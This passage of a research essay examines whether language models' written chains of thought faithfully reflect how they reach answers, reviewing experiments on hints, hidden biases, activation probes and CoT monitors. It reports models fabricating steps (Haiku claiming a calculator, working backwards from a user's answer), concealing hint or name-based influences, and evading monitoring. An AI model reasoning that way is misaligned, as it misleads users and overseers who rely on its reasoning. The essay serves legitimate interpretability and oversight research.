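*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how strongly this can distort tests that corrupt written steps. The experiments used school word problems whose reference solutions end with an answer line. Corrupting the last third of these solutions cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. Most of the drop came from corrupting the answer line, not the reasoning before it. After Garcia removed that line, corrupting the last third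 lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows the accuracy of the same model on 300 problems per condition.

| Steps | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

A correct answer line was almost enough by itself for the model to answer correctly. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the steps could also lead the model to the answer. The model solved only 6% of such problems from the question alone, so silent computation from the question can explain little of that gain. When the answer line was right, the steps looked idle, although some were redundant.

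The answer line matters less in some larger models. When given correct steps and a wrong answer line, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave that wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B 1% of the time. Wang and Wei found that their models lost little accuracy without stated answers. When they replaced cues to the right answer with cues to a wrong one, the models followed the false cues about 6% to 8% of the time.

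Researchers could remove stated answers before testing the text alone, but the edit itself can change the model's output. Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With that text in place, Qwen 2.5 7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. Removing the answer line also leaves any copies of the answer in the calculations.

### How existing measures score redundant reasoning

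Several measures of faithfulness leave the silent route intact, so they tend to give redundant and idle reasoning similar scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and by presenting each sentence alone. They combine the results in one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Necessity is the share of sentence removals that change the answer, and sufficiency is the share of single sentences that recover it. Redundant and idle chains would both score near 0 on necessity, because the silent route keeps the answer the same whichever sentences remain.

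Reasoning can get such a score even when the model depends on it. On school word problems, written reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 2% to 96%. But removing one sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time, and a single sentence on its own recovered the answer 90.9% of the time, which gives a score of 0.001. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding and separate it from "decorative" reasoning by comparing accuracy with and without the written reasoning. That comparison can't identify redundant reasoning, because such reasoning barely improves accuracy.

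They recognise that redundancy could explain low necessity, and try to rule it out with a bound. If a model has *k* independent pathways that each suffice, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them. It follows that

necessity ≤ 1/*k*, and so *k* ≤ 1/necessity.

When GPT-5.4 judged whether short reviews were positive, its necessity was 0.1%, which implies at most 1,000 pathways. Basu and Chakraborty reverse this inequality, concluding that there would have to be at least 1,000, and so reject redundancy as implausible. But two pathways are enough to bring necessity down to zero. If the written reasoning and the silent route can each produce the answer alone, removing a sentence disrupts at most the written reasoning, and the silent route still produces the same answer. The bound therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews is idle, though it may well be.

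Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use three tests based on the probability of the model's original answer. If *p* is that probability with the original reasoning and *p*′ is the probability without reasoning, then

necessity = (log *p* − log *p*′) / −(log *p* + log *p*′).

Substantivity uses the same formula, but *p*′ is the probability after unrelated reasoning of the same length replaces the original. Paraphrasability compares the original with a reworded version and is negative if rewording makes the answer less likely. The table applies these formulas to the invented accuracies, treated as probabilities, on the assumption that unrelated reasoning doesn't disturb the silent route and that rewording has no effect.

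| Test | Redundant reasoning | Idle reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.12 | 0 |
| Substantivity | 0.12 | 0 |
| Paraphrasability | 0 | 0 |

Because the formula compares logarithms, it can exaggerate small differences between probabilities close to 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 would give a necessity of 0.82. A redundant chain could therefore score anywhere from almost 0 to quite high, depending on how much it raises the model's confidence. If the chain adds little, it would look like post-hoc reasoning, for which Liu and colleagues expect a necessity near 0.

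They checked the tests on models they had trained to reason badly in specific ways. To produce post-hoc reasoning, they put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write the same reasoning they had used to train a normal model. They hold that this reasoning could not contribute to the answer. But it might have been enough to produce the answer even if the prompt had not included it, so their example of post-hoc reasoning could be redundant rather than idle.

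Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, edited activations instead of text. At the reasoning tokens, they inserted activations from a matching prompt without reasoning, and measured the fall in the log probability of a reference answer. They made the same replacement at random tokens outside the reasoning as a control. If the two falls are Δ(text) and Δ(control), then

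mediation index = max(0, Δ(text) − Δ(control)) / (Δ(text) + Δ(control)).

The bypass score is 1 minus this index. The main test covered only eight prompts, on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The index was 0 on both general questions, between 0 and 0.125 on the three arithmetic problems, and 0, 0.37 and 0.56 on the three logic problems. The model got the problem with the highest index wrong.

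Sathyanarayanan and colleagues read index values near 0 as a sign that the model computes its answer independently of the reasoning. A redundant chain would also score near 0, because the silent route would keep the answer likely after the replacement. The index is also 0 if the control tokens matter at least as much as the reasoning. On two of the four prompts with an index of 0, replacing the control tokens caused large falls at some layers, so those zeros are weak evidence that the reasoning was idle.

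## What if the silent route and the written one rest on different reasons?

The silent and written routes can reach the same answer for the same reasons or for different ones. Suppose a user asks for 204 + 443 and adds, "I got 647." The model writes its usual partial sums and outputs 647. If its silent route also adds the two numbers, both routes rest on the same reasons. But the silent route might take 647 from the user's remark, or from a memory of the same sum in the training data. The written arithmetic would be correct in all three cases.

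To tell whether the two routes rest on different reasons, researchers have to change the considerations so that they support different answers. Switching the routes on and off would not reveal this, because each route gives 647 by itself whether or not the reasons differ. The table shows what the silent route would produce after such a change.

| Prompt | If it adds the numbers | If it copies the user |
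|---|---|---|
| 204 + 443, user suggests 647 | 647 | 647 |
| 204 + 443, user suggests 657 | 647 | 657 |
| 205 + 443, user suggests 647 | 648 | 647 |

Someone who reads the partial sums learns why 647 is correct. They will probably also conclude that the model would ignore a user's mistake, which may be false. Checking the steps won't show whether it is, because they only describe the arithmetic. Reasoning can therefore mislead a reader about what the answer depends on even when every statement in it is true.

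The silent and written routes can rest on the same reasons even when they use different methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When the model adds two numbers silently, separate pathways work out the last digit and the rough size of the total. For 36 + 59, one component responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favors a result ending in 5. People don't usually write addition out this way, but the silent and written methods both depend only on the two numbers.

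### Three traced calculations

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three pieces of written reasoning. They built a more interpretable copy of the model by replacing some of its components with 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. They followed the connections between active features to see what had produced a particular word, then checked the result by suppressing some of the features in the original model.

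In one case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and it computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

In the third case, Haiku needed the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its output away from 0.8.

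The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested. Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer on the cosine problem, but it always reached the right answer on the square root problem, despite some second-guessing.

The cosine is about 0.755 with the angle in radians, so anyone with a calculator could have caught the false step. But if the user's answer had been correct, working backwards from it would have produced a correct cosine, and the reasoning would have looked like an ordinary calculation. The suggestion influenced the answer through the written 0.8, so this is not a case of two independent routes.

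In another of their examples, Haiku reached an answer for two different reasons in a single forward pass. It completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, which looks more like a memorised association. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento", so the direct connection was too weak to preserve the original answer. A written explanation that mentioned Texas would have described the stronger pathway and left out the direct one.

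Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated. But their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The three calculations show that each kind of reasoning occurs, but not how often.

### A preference for yes or no

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated reasons behind models' answers to prompts that contained no hint. They asked models to compare two things, such as the release dates of two films, then reversed the order and asked again, so that one correct answer was "yes" and the other "no". A model that tends to say "no" to such questions will get one of them right for a reason it doesn't write down.

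They used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model's share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from one half.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this bias.

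The table shows results for some of the 16 models and settings tested. "Thinking" means the model first wrote a long reasoning passage, up to the stated number of tokens.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
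| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (64,000) | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (1,000) | 0.04% |

The rate was higher for the Llama model without chat training than for the one with it, so a learned habit of pleasing users can't be the whole explanation. The lowest rate partly reflects caution. With 1,000 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000 tokens, when it sometimes made up reasons for an answer instead. Arcuschin and colleagues collected more responses for the eight models and settings with low rates, and about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

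In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lay south of the salt flat, it correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses. In the published example, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat lay south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 responses. In the published example for this question, it claimed that the comparison isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

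The model answered "no" to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time, which suggests that both geography and the bias influenced its answers. With geography alone, it would always have answered "no" to the first question and never to the second, while the bias alone would have produced about the same rate for both. The correct answer to the first question may therefore have had two sufficient causes, one in the text and one outside it. A reader couldn't tell this from the response, since its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

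In other pairs, the models changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film different release dates. Cox and colleagues produced similar invented facts by steering. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. In that case, the model would be reasoning from its text, which would contain a mistake. They think a bias is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of it before the model had written anything.

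They also found gaps in the written arguments for some correct answers to difficult problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested a single example for *n* = 2 and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Such shortcuts appeared in 13 of its 69 correct solutions, and in 5 of 114 when it used thinking. In these cases the answer must have come partly from something other than a valid proof, perhaps a guess or a memory. A reader can find these gaps by checking the logic, but there are none in the reasoning about the Ajay River.

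### Hints that act through the text

A hidden reason can also influence the answer by changing what the model writes. *Thought Branches* measured this effect in its transplant experiment, which copied reasoning shaped by an unmentioned hint into prompts without the hint. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and 40 MMLU questions on which the hint had made a certain wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely.

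The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". A model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and the hint slightly biases each choice. For example, the model wrote the word "Wait" 30% less often in its reasoning when it had a hint.

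The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer, since it led to the hinted answer even when the hint was gone. It carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. One participant in the discussion of *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post about this work, adds that when a plausible step and a productive one differ, the model generally writes the plausible one.

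These hints pointed to wrong answers, so an expert might have found an error somewhere in the reasoning. A second experiment, on job applications, involves judgements that are harder to check. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT position and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 responses for each version of eight prompts, grouped similar sentences together and calculated each group's effect:

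effect = average of [P(interview | text including the sentence) − P(interview | text before the sentence)].

Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. Sentences about traits unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often reduced it too. The model wrote some kinds of sentence more often for one name than for another, and the researchers found that these differences help explain its biased decisions.

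A remark that a candidate's earlier job was more senior can be true, and it can lower the chance of an interview. But if the model is more likely to make the remark about one candidate than about another with the same résumé and a different name, the name is also part of the explanation. The reader sees a true consideration that affected the decision but can't see why the model mentioned it.

### Detecting hidden reasons in activations

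If the text doesn't reveal a hint's influence, the activations might. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question without a hint, and then once for every option with a hint in its favor. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly already given, or a label marking the correct choice. They sorted the responses into three main types:

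- *Motivated.* The model switches to the hinted option.
- *Resistant.* It keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint.
- *Aligned.* It gives the hinted option both with and without the hint.

Motivated responses were most common after the supposed earlier answer and least common after the label. The models switched answers least often on algebra problems and much more often on everyday-knowledge questions.

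For the expert and label hints, the researchers removed responses that mentioned the hint. They then trained probes to distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones, and compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. A probe applied before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better, although the margin was smaller for Llama. When the early probes had to distinguish motivated responses from both other types, their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, so they made many mistakes.

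These probes may have detected whether the model finds the hinted option plausible, rather than the hint's influence. A probe could do fairly well that way because hints that match the model's original answer will often be correct, as the model often is, while the hints behind motivated responses will more often be wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour.

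They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favored. On MMLU questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-8B was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. At the end of the reasoning, the probes could identify the hinted option even when the model had not followed the hint, so they weren't just detecting the final answer, and a hint that probes can read is not necessarily one that the model used.

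The aligned responses come closest to an answer settled twice, because the model chose the hinted option from the question alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin treat them as cases where the hint made no difference. But the hint might have contributed to some of them, and might even have been sufficient by itself. Comparing answers with and without the hint cannot reveal this, because the question produces the same answer when the hint is removed. A probe trained on these labels learns to classify such responses as free of the hint's influence.

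### Clues that are too complex to use silently

Most of these hidden reasons are simple. A model needs very little computation to copy an expert's choice or favor "no". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an experiment with harder clues in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, then checked whether an automated monitor could tell that a model had used one. When the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, its text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

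We would expect this if the silent route allows only limited computation. If a clue gives the answer through a long calculation, the model has to write out at least part of it, where the monitor can see it. A participant in the forum discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* makes a similar point about an earlier study that found models often failing to mention hints. The participant argues that the hidden reasoning in that study was simple enough to happen easily within one forward pass, whereas a long plan would have to appear in the text.

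METR's result is reassuring about complex reasons because it applies when the model can't use the clue without writing. It doesn't extend to overdetermined answers. There the silent route is sufficient by definition, so a simple clue can support the answer while the text presents a separate derivation. As models learn to do more without writing, they will also be able to use more complex clues silently.

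Two different quantities can make a model look honest in such tests. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a forum post on a related experiment, separates them. The share of responses that follow a clue without revealing it is

P(follows and conceals) = P(follows) × P(conceals | follows).

A model that follows 80% of clues and conceals their influence in 5% of those cases has an overall concealment rate of 4%. So does a model that follows 5% of clues and conceals their influence in 80% of those cases, but its text is far less informative when a clue does influence it. According to the post, a model may ignore a complex clue because it can't decode it, which doesn't show whether it would conceal a clue it could use.

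Newer models may follow simple hints less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, which made the tests less informative. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that such tests have stopped working. If a model rarely switches to a hinted answer, researchers have few chances to check whether it mentions the hint, but the hint could still add support to answers the model would have given anyway.

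### Observations that would show shared reasons

Agreement on the original question is not evidence that two routes share their reasons. Researchers would have to change the prompt in many ways and compare how each route responds. For each change *c*, let *S*(*c*) be the answer when the model has to respond immediately, and *T*(*c*) the answer that a fresh run reaches from the newly written reasoning alone. Then

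agreement = share of changes with *S*(*c*) = *T*(*c*), among those that alter at least one of the two answers.

The restriction matters because changes that affect neither answer would inflate the score. In the addition example, changing 443 to 453 should turn both answers into 657. If only the written answer changes, the silent route probably depends on something else, though it may just be worse at arithmetic.

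High agreement is not enough to show that the two routes share the reasons given in the text, because a hint could be influencing both. If the user suggests 657, the model might give 657 when it answers immediately and also write partial sums that arrive at 657, as Haiku did with its cosine. The routes would then share a reason that the text leaves out. (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving it out need not make the reasoning unfaithful.) Researchers would therefore also need to find that neither answer changes when they alter the user's suggestion, the order of the question or a candidate's name.

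An immediate answer comes from a separate run, so the silent route might work differently while the model is writing its reasoning. A more direct test would be to replace features within a single run, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. If the written reasoning names Texas as a step, and replacing the internal Texas features with California ones changes the silent answer to Sacramento, then the silent route depends on that step too.

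These tests can only cover considerations that someone thought to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect the preference for "no" because they asked each question in both directions. If they had asked only whether the Ajay River lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been right 99% of the time, and they would have had no reason to suspect a bias.

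## Should reasoning that was real but not needed count as faithful?

A mathematics student may know the answer to an exam problem on sight, derive it anyway, and hand in whatever the derivation gives. Researchers who had probed a model for early answers used this example in a forum post to explain why an early answer doesn't prove that the reasoning after it is unfaithful, since the model may also be deriving an answer it already knows. The person who recalls the answer to 4 + 7 and then writes out the steps outwardly does the same thing, but Kang and colleagues call those steps a rationalisation.

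Both people know the answer before they write out correct working. The student still takes the final answer from the derivation, and would presumably stop and check if it gave a different result, while the other person takes the answer from memory. Neither needed to write anything, so a test of whether the working was necessary would not tell them apart.

Whether the student's working counts as faithful depends on the standard. Researchers have proposed or assumed at least four:

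- *Dependence.* The answer must hang on the text, so that different text would have led to a different answer.
- *Accuracy.* The text must describe a computation that took place and led to the answer, whether or not the model needed it.
- *Completeness.* The text must also disclose anything else important that led to the answer, including an early silent answer.
- *Usefulness.* The text must help a reader check the answer or predict what the model will do.

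### Dependence on the text

Lanham and colleagues give the main argument for requiring that the answer depend on the written reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning doesn't change the answer, so they see "no strong reason to believe" that it would be faithful. If the answer came from elsewhere, the text didn't have to match the process that produced the answer, and the model could have written any plausible working. If the answer does depend on the text, fewer kinds of unfaithfulness are possible, though the model might still do hidden computation while it writes or encode information in its choice of words. They therefore use each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure, and don't treat any of them as proof of faithfulness.

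The standard has a weak and a strict form. With *Z*, *X* and *Y* again standing for the question, the written reasoning and the answer, the weak form requires only that P(*Y* | *Z*, *X*) change when someone changes *X* and keeps *Z* fixed. The strict form requires that

P(*Y* | *Z*, *X*) = P(*Y* | *X*),

so that the question adds nothing once the text is there. Reasoning that was real but not needed fails the strict form, because the silent route would still carry information from the question to the answer if someone altered the text. It may pass or fail the weak form, depending on the alteration. Deleting the text leaves the answer unchanged, while a misleading text may overturn it.

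The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that strict dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for what people usually mean by faithfulness. It isn't necessary because the causal structure could be

text ← silent reasoning → answer.

On an easy question, a model may settle on an answer in one forward pass, and its written reasoning and its answer then both express the same thinking. The text could accurately describe that thinking even if changing the text would not change the answer. Nor is text necessarily faithful because the answer depends on it. A model could write that the answer is A because of B, while its choice of words covertly encoded a different argument for A, based on C. The answer would then depend on the text, but not on the reasons a reader finds there.

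The same post uses a thought experiment to discuss models that ignore planted mistakes. Someone asks you which language people in Paris mostly speak. A machine then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before the last word of the answer. If you say "French", you contradict what the machine made you say, and an experimenter who tests whether your answer depends on those sentences will call you unfaithful. To count as faithful, you would have to say "Italian", which you know is false. Cox and colleagues make the same point about a model trained to be helpful and honest. If the model can answer a question in one forward pass but receives a scratchpad containing a mistake, giving the right answer is perhaps the better behaviour, yet it would count as unfaithful.

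In their experiments, misleading text overturned far more answers on anachronisms than on social chemistry. By the dependence standard, the reasoning on anachronisms therefore counts as more faithful, even though the models rarely needed it. A high score there reflects how readily the models defer to whatever text is in the context, rather than how honestly they report the way they reached an answer.

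A defender of dependence can reply that the Paris example confuses good behaviour with good explanation. The person who says "French" has behaved well, but the sentences about Italian still don't explain the answer. If a model gives the right answer after a false derivation, the answer must have come from somewhere else, and a reader would want to know that.

This reply works for the altered text, and nostalgebraist doesn't deny it. The dispute is over what it implies about text the model writes itself. A model that knows the answer would not have written the corrupted argument, so its response to that argument may reveal little about its ordinary reasoning. Kang and colleagues' attention experiment gives this worry some support, since altering a number seemed to make the model rely on it less. A failed test therefore shows that the model had another source for the answer, but not that the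 original text misdescribed anything, so the student's case remains unresolved.

Part of nostalgebraist's criticism doesn't apply to the work of Lanham and colleagues, though. They measured how often answers changed, which is closer to the weak form and allows for degrees. The post describes the research as a test of the strict form, in which the answer is a function of the text alone.

### Accuracy about a computation that took place

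Kang and colleagues define causation and faithfulness separately. They call a description causal if it determines the output, and a justification if it doesn't. A description is faithful if it accurately describes the model's computation from input to output. They conclude that a causal description is always faithful, while a justification may or may not be.

They don't keep to this throughout. When they discuss how the model continues after an error, they call visible justifications "necessarily unfaithful". Perhaps they mean that the visible signs, such as an extra step that cancels an error, are evidence of a process the text doesn't describe. The claim that causal reasoning is always faithful also holds only if each step affects the output through its stated meaning, because a text with a covert message would determine the output without describing how.

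They test accuracy with causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a simple causal diagram correctly describes a complicated system. The text for 111 + 435 implies a diagram of 17 numbers, with arrows such as those from 511 and 30 to 541. The diagram is faithful if parts of the model's computation play the roles of these numbers and influence one another as the arrows indicate. The text is also causal only if those parts are the written numbers themselves. So the text would be faithful if the model silently added 400, 30 and 5 in that order, even if the written numbers had no effect on the answer.

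This standard fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness better than dependence does, since their definition concerns the process behind a prediction and doesn't require that process to be the only one available. Its verdicts also stay stable as models improve. Suppose a small model needs its partial sums to reach 647, and a larger model carries out the same sums in its text but could have answered immediately. The larger model's text describes its derivation as well as the small model's does. Under the dependence standard, the larger model's reasoning would count as less faithful only because the model had a second way to reach the answer.

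But accuracy alone may be too weak a standard. To write 604, a model has to compute 604 somehow, so even idle text describes a computation that took place. The standard must therefore also require that the computation led to the answer. Redundant reasoning then passes, while idle reasoning fails unless the silent route used the same steps. Showing accuracy then again requires causal evidence, including evidence from an unaltered run that the written derivation was used and not just available as a backup.

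A more basic objection is that nobody can compare a text with the model's process, because nobody knows that process in full. nostalgebraist thinks this is why researchers turned to the easier question of dependence. Researchers can now make the comparison in a few cases, such as when Claude 3.5 Haiku computed a square root the way its text implied, but not for long reasoning in large models. This limit is a good reason to be cautious about calling any particular text accurate, but it doesn't make dependence a better definition of faithfulness.

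### The view that the reasoning proper is latent

The standards so far assume that a model's written reasoning could be its actual reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues against making this the default assumption. Wang compares three hypotheses about what mainly produces the answer when a model reasons in several steps: the content of the visible text, the amount of computation regardless of its form, or a sequence of internal states that carry the model's intermediate commitments. Under the third hypothesis, the text is only a "partial interface" that sometimes reflects these states and sometimes disturbs them.

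The hypotheses lead to different predictions. If the meaning of the text determines the answer, changing that meaning should affect the answer more than any other intervention. If only the amount of computation matters, other ways of adding computation should work about as well as meaningful steps. If internal states determine the answer, the model's commitments should often appear in those states before the words or separately from them, and changing those states should alter the reasoning even when the text is incomplete or missing.

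Wang judges that the evidence favors internal states, citing probes that detect whether an answer is correct before the text reveals it and steering that improves reasoning without a written chain of thought. Wang concedes that many of these experiments didn't hold the amount of computation fixed, and that a probe alone shows only when information is present. The visible text can still be what matters when a system forces the answer to depend on it, as when it passes the written steps to a program that executes them. Internal states would lose support as the default explanation if well-matched experiments repeatedly found that changing the text had more influence than changing internal states, or that extra computation alone gave the same gains.

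A forward pass has limited depth, so long calculations have to pass their intermediate results through written tokens, which counts against the general claim. nostalgebraist therefore calls the tokens a bottleneck and sees reading them as an unusually direct way to study the model. On competition problems, filler improves results only slightly compared with real steps, which also suggests that the content matters when a problem is hard enough.

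Wang could answer that the reasoning still happens in internal states between one token and the next. That is true of everything a language model writes, which makes the view hard to refute. Wang criticises the hypothesis about computation for being able to explain almost any result after the fact, but Wang's own view may have the same problem, because it allows text either to report the real reasoning or to disturb it. The stated conditions for abandoning the view reduce that risk, although experimenters would need a way to decide when a change to the text and a change to the activations are equally large.

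If Wang is right, dependence becomes a less natural standard, because most of the reasoning would happen outside the text. Accuracy still works as a standard, because a partial interface can report the reasoning correctly. The two sides could also agree on all the facts about the student who knows the answer on sight. Both the silent route and the text reach 647, and the two sides would disagree only about which to call the reasoning.

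### Disclosure of the early answer

Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning unfaithful because the text does not disclose the model's confidence. This objection would apply even if every written step were correct. Their argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that conversation relies on cooperation. Listeners assume that speakers will be relevant, have evidence for what they say, say neither too much nor too little, and be clear. Training that rewards correct answers tends to favor relevance and evidence, but does little to encourage brevity or disclosure that the answer is already settled. A monitor that assumes a cooperative speaker wrote the text will mistake a long deliberation for real doubt.

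The student's working could mislead a teacher in the same way, even though every line of it would be true. A teacher who sees two pages of algebra will probably assume that the student needed them, and may conclude that the student was unsure or would have failed without paper. Boppana and colleagues conclude that written reasoning of this kind is a poor guide to when a model committed to its answer, how uncertain it was and why it chose that answer. They concede that Grice's framework is less helpful for explaining why models rationalise answers they reached for other reasons.

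Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a more demanding standard. They ask for four properties together:

- *Causal relevance.* If someone could replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior factor.
- *Completeness.* The text must disclose every critical cause of the conclusion.
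- *Soundness.* The steps should follow the appropriate rules, such as those of logic or law. This one is less strict, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

Redundant reasoning does poorly when faithfulness is judged by what caused the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that might find √144 by recalling it as a fact, calculating it, and matching it to similar problems, all at once. Removing a written step then has little effect on the answer, so they count that step as causally irrelevant. The text also omits the silent routes, which are causes of the answer too.

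They have good reason to care about omissions. In one experiment they cite, researchers arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed this pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, so people relying on them could not have predicted the errors.

It is hard to decide which omissions matter. nostalgebraist points out that a human decision can depend on more factors than anyone could list, and that we don't call an ordinary explanation unfaithful for leaving some out. Barez and colleagues agree that a text need not report every internal computation and may be simplified, like a scientific model. But they also say that a faithful text must describe all the important pathways, and that a text that helps cause the answer but omits some of them is only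 partly transparent. A silent route that could have produced the answer alone is hard to dismiss as unimportant, so by their standard the student's working is partly transparent at best.

Barez and colleagues consider whether this holds models to a higher standard than people, and defend doing so. People in critical professions can be questioned against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without such checks. Training can also teach a model, by design or by accident, to leave its aims out of its written reasoning. And inspecting a model's activations is acceptable in a way that inspecting a person's thoughts usually isn't. The argument about training is the strongest because it gives a reason to expect important omissions. The argument about inspection could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if researchers can read an early answer from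 the activations, the chain of thought doesn't have to include it.

In the student's case, completeness would take only one sentence, such as "I think this is 647, and I'll check it by adding the parts." But if developers rewarded a model for writing such sentences, it might write them whether or not it had an early answer. Someone would have to compare the sentence with a probe or a forced answer to check that it meets the accuracy standard.

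### Usefulness to a reader

We could also judge the text by what readers can do with it, rather than by how it relates to the model's process. Barez and colleagues describe this view but don't adopt it as their standard for explanation. Suppose a medical model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation doesn't describe what the model did, but it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Monitoring can also work with incomplete text, as long as the text contains some sign of a harmful intention.

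nostalgebraist supports this view by comparing chains of thought with other interpretability methods. Imagine a tool that replaces one part of a network and writes an English account of what that part is doing, with no loss of performance. Researchers would treat it as a breakthrough. They would probably also find that editing the English sometimes failed to change the network's output, because later components made up for the edit. Such self-repair affects other interpretability methods too, and researchers don't abandon those methods because of it.

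In the medical example, if the next patient resembles the training cases only superficially, the model may copy the wrong diagnosis and write an explanation as fluent as one for a correct diagnosis. A doctor who has learned to trust the explanations will be less likely to notice the error.

To find out how much researchers rely on written reasoning, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's real computation. This figure may be much too high. A person also classified 100 of the papers and disagreed with GPT-4o about ten that it had marked as relying on the text in this way. Most of the ten used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that the text explained the model. Barez and colleagues added further checks for papers on medicine and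 autonomous systems, where the shares were 14 of 35 and 14 of 37.

The usefulness standard combines two purposes that can come apart. One is to check the answer. Anyone can confirm that 204 + 400 is 604 and follow the sums to 647, however the model got there. The other is to predict the model, which requires that the model respond to the considerations in its text. Researchers could measure this by asking people to predict its answers to altered questions:

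gain = share predicted correctly with the text − share predicted correctly without it.

A textbook solution would work as well as the model's own text for checking an answer, although it describes nothing about the model. This usefulness is a good reason to ask for written reasoning, but it has little to do with faithfulness. How well a text predicts the model is more relevant to faithfulness. But a text could predict the model well without influencing any answer, if the model's silent computation happened to respond to the same facts.

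### Beliefs with more than one sufficient reason

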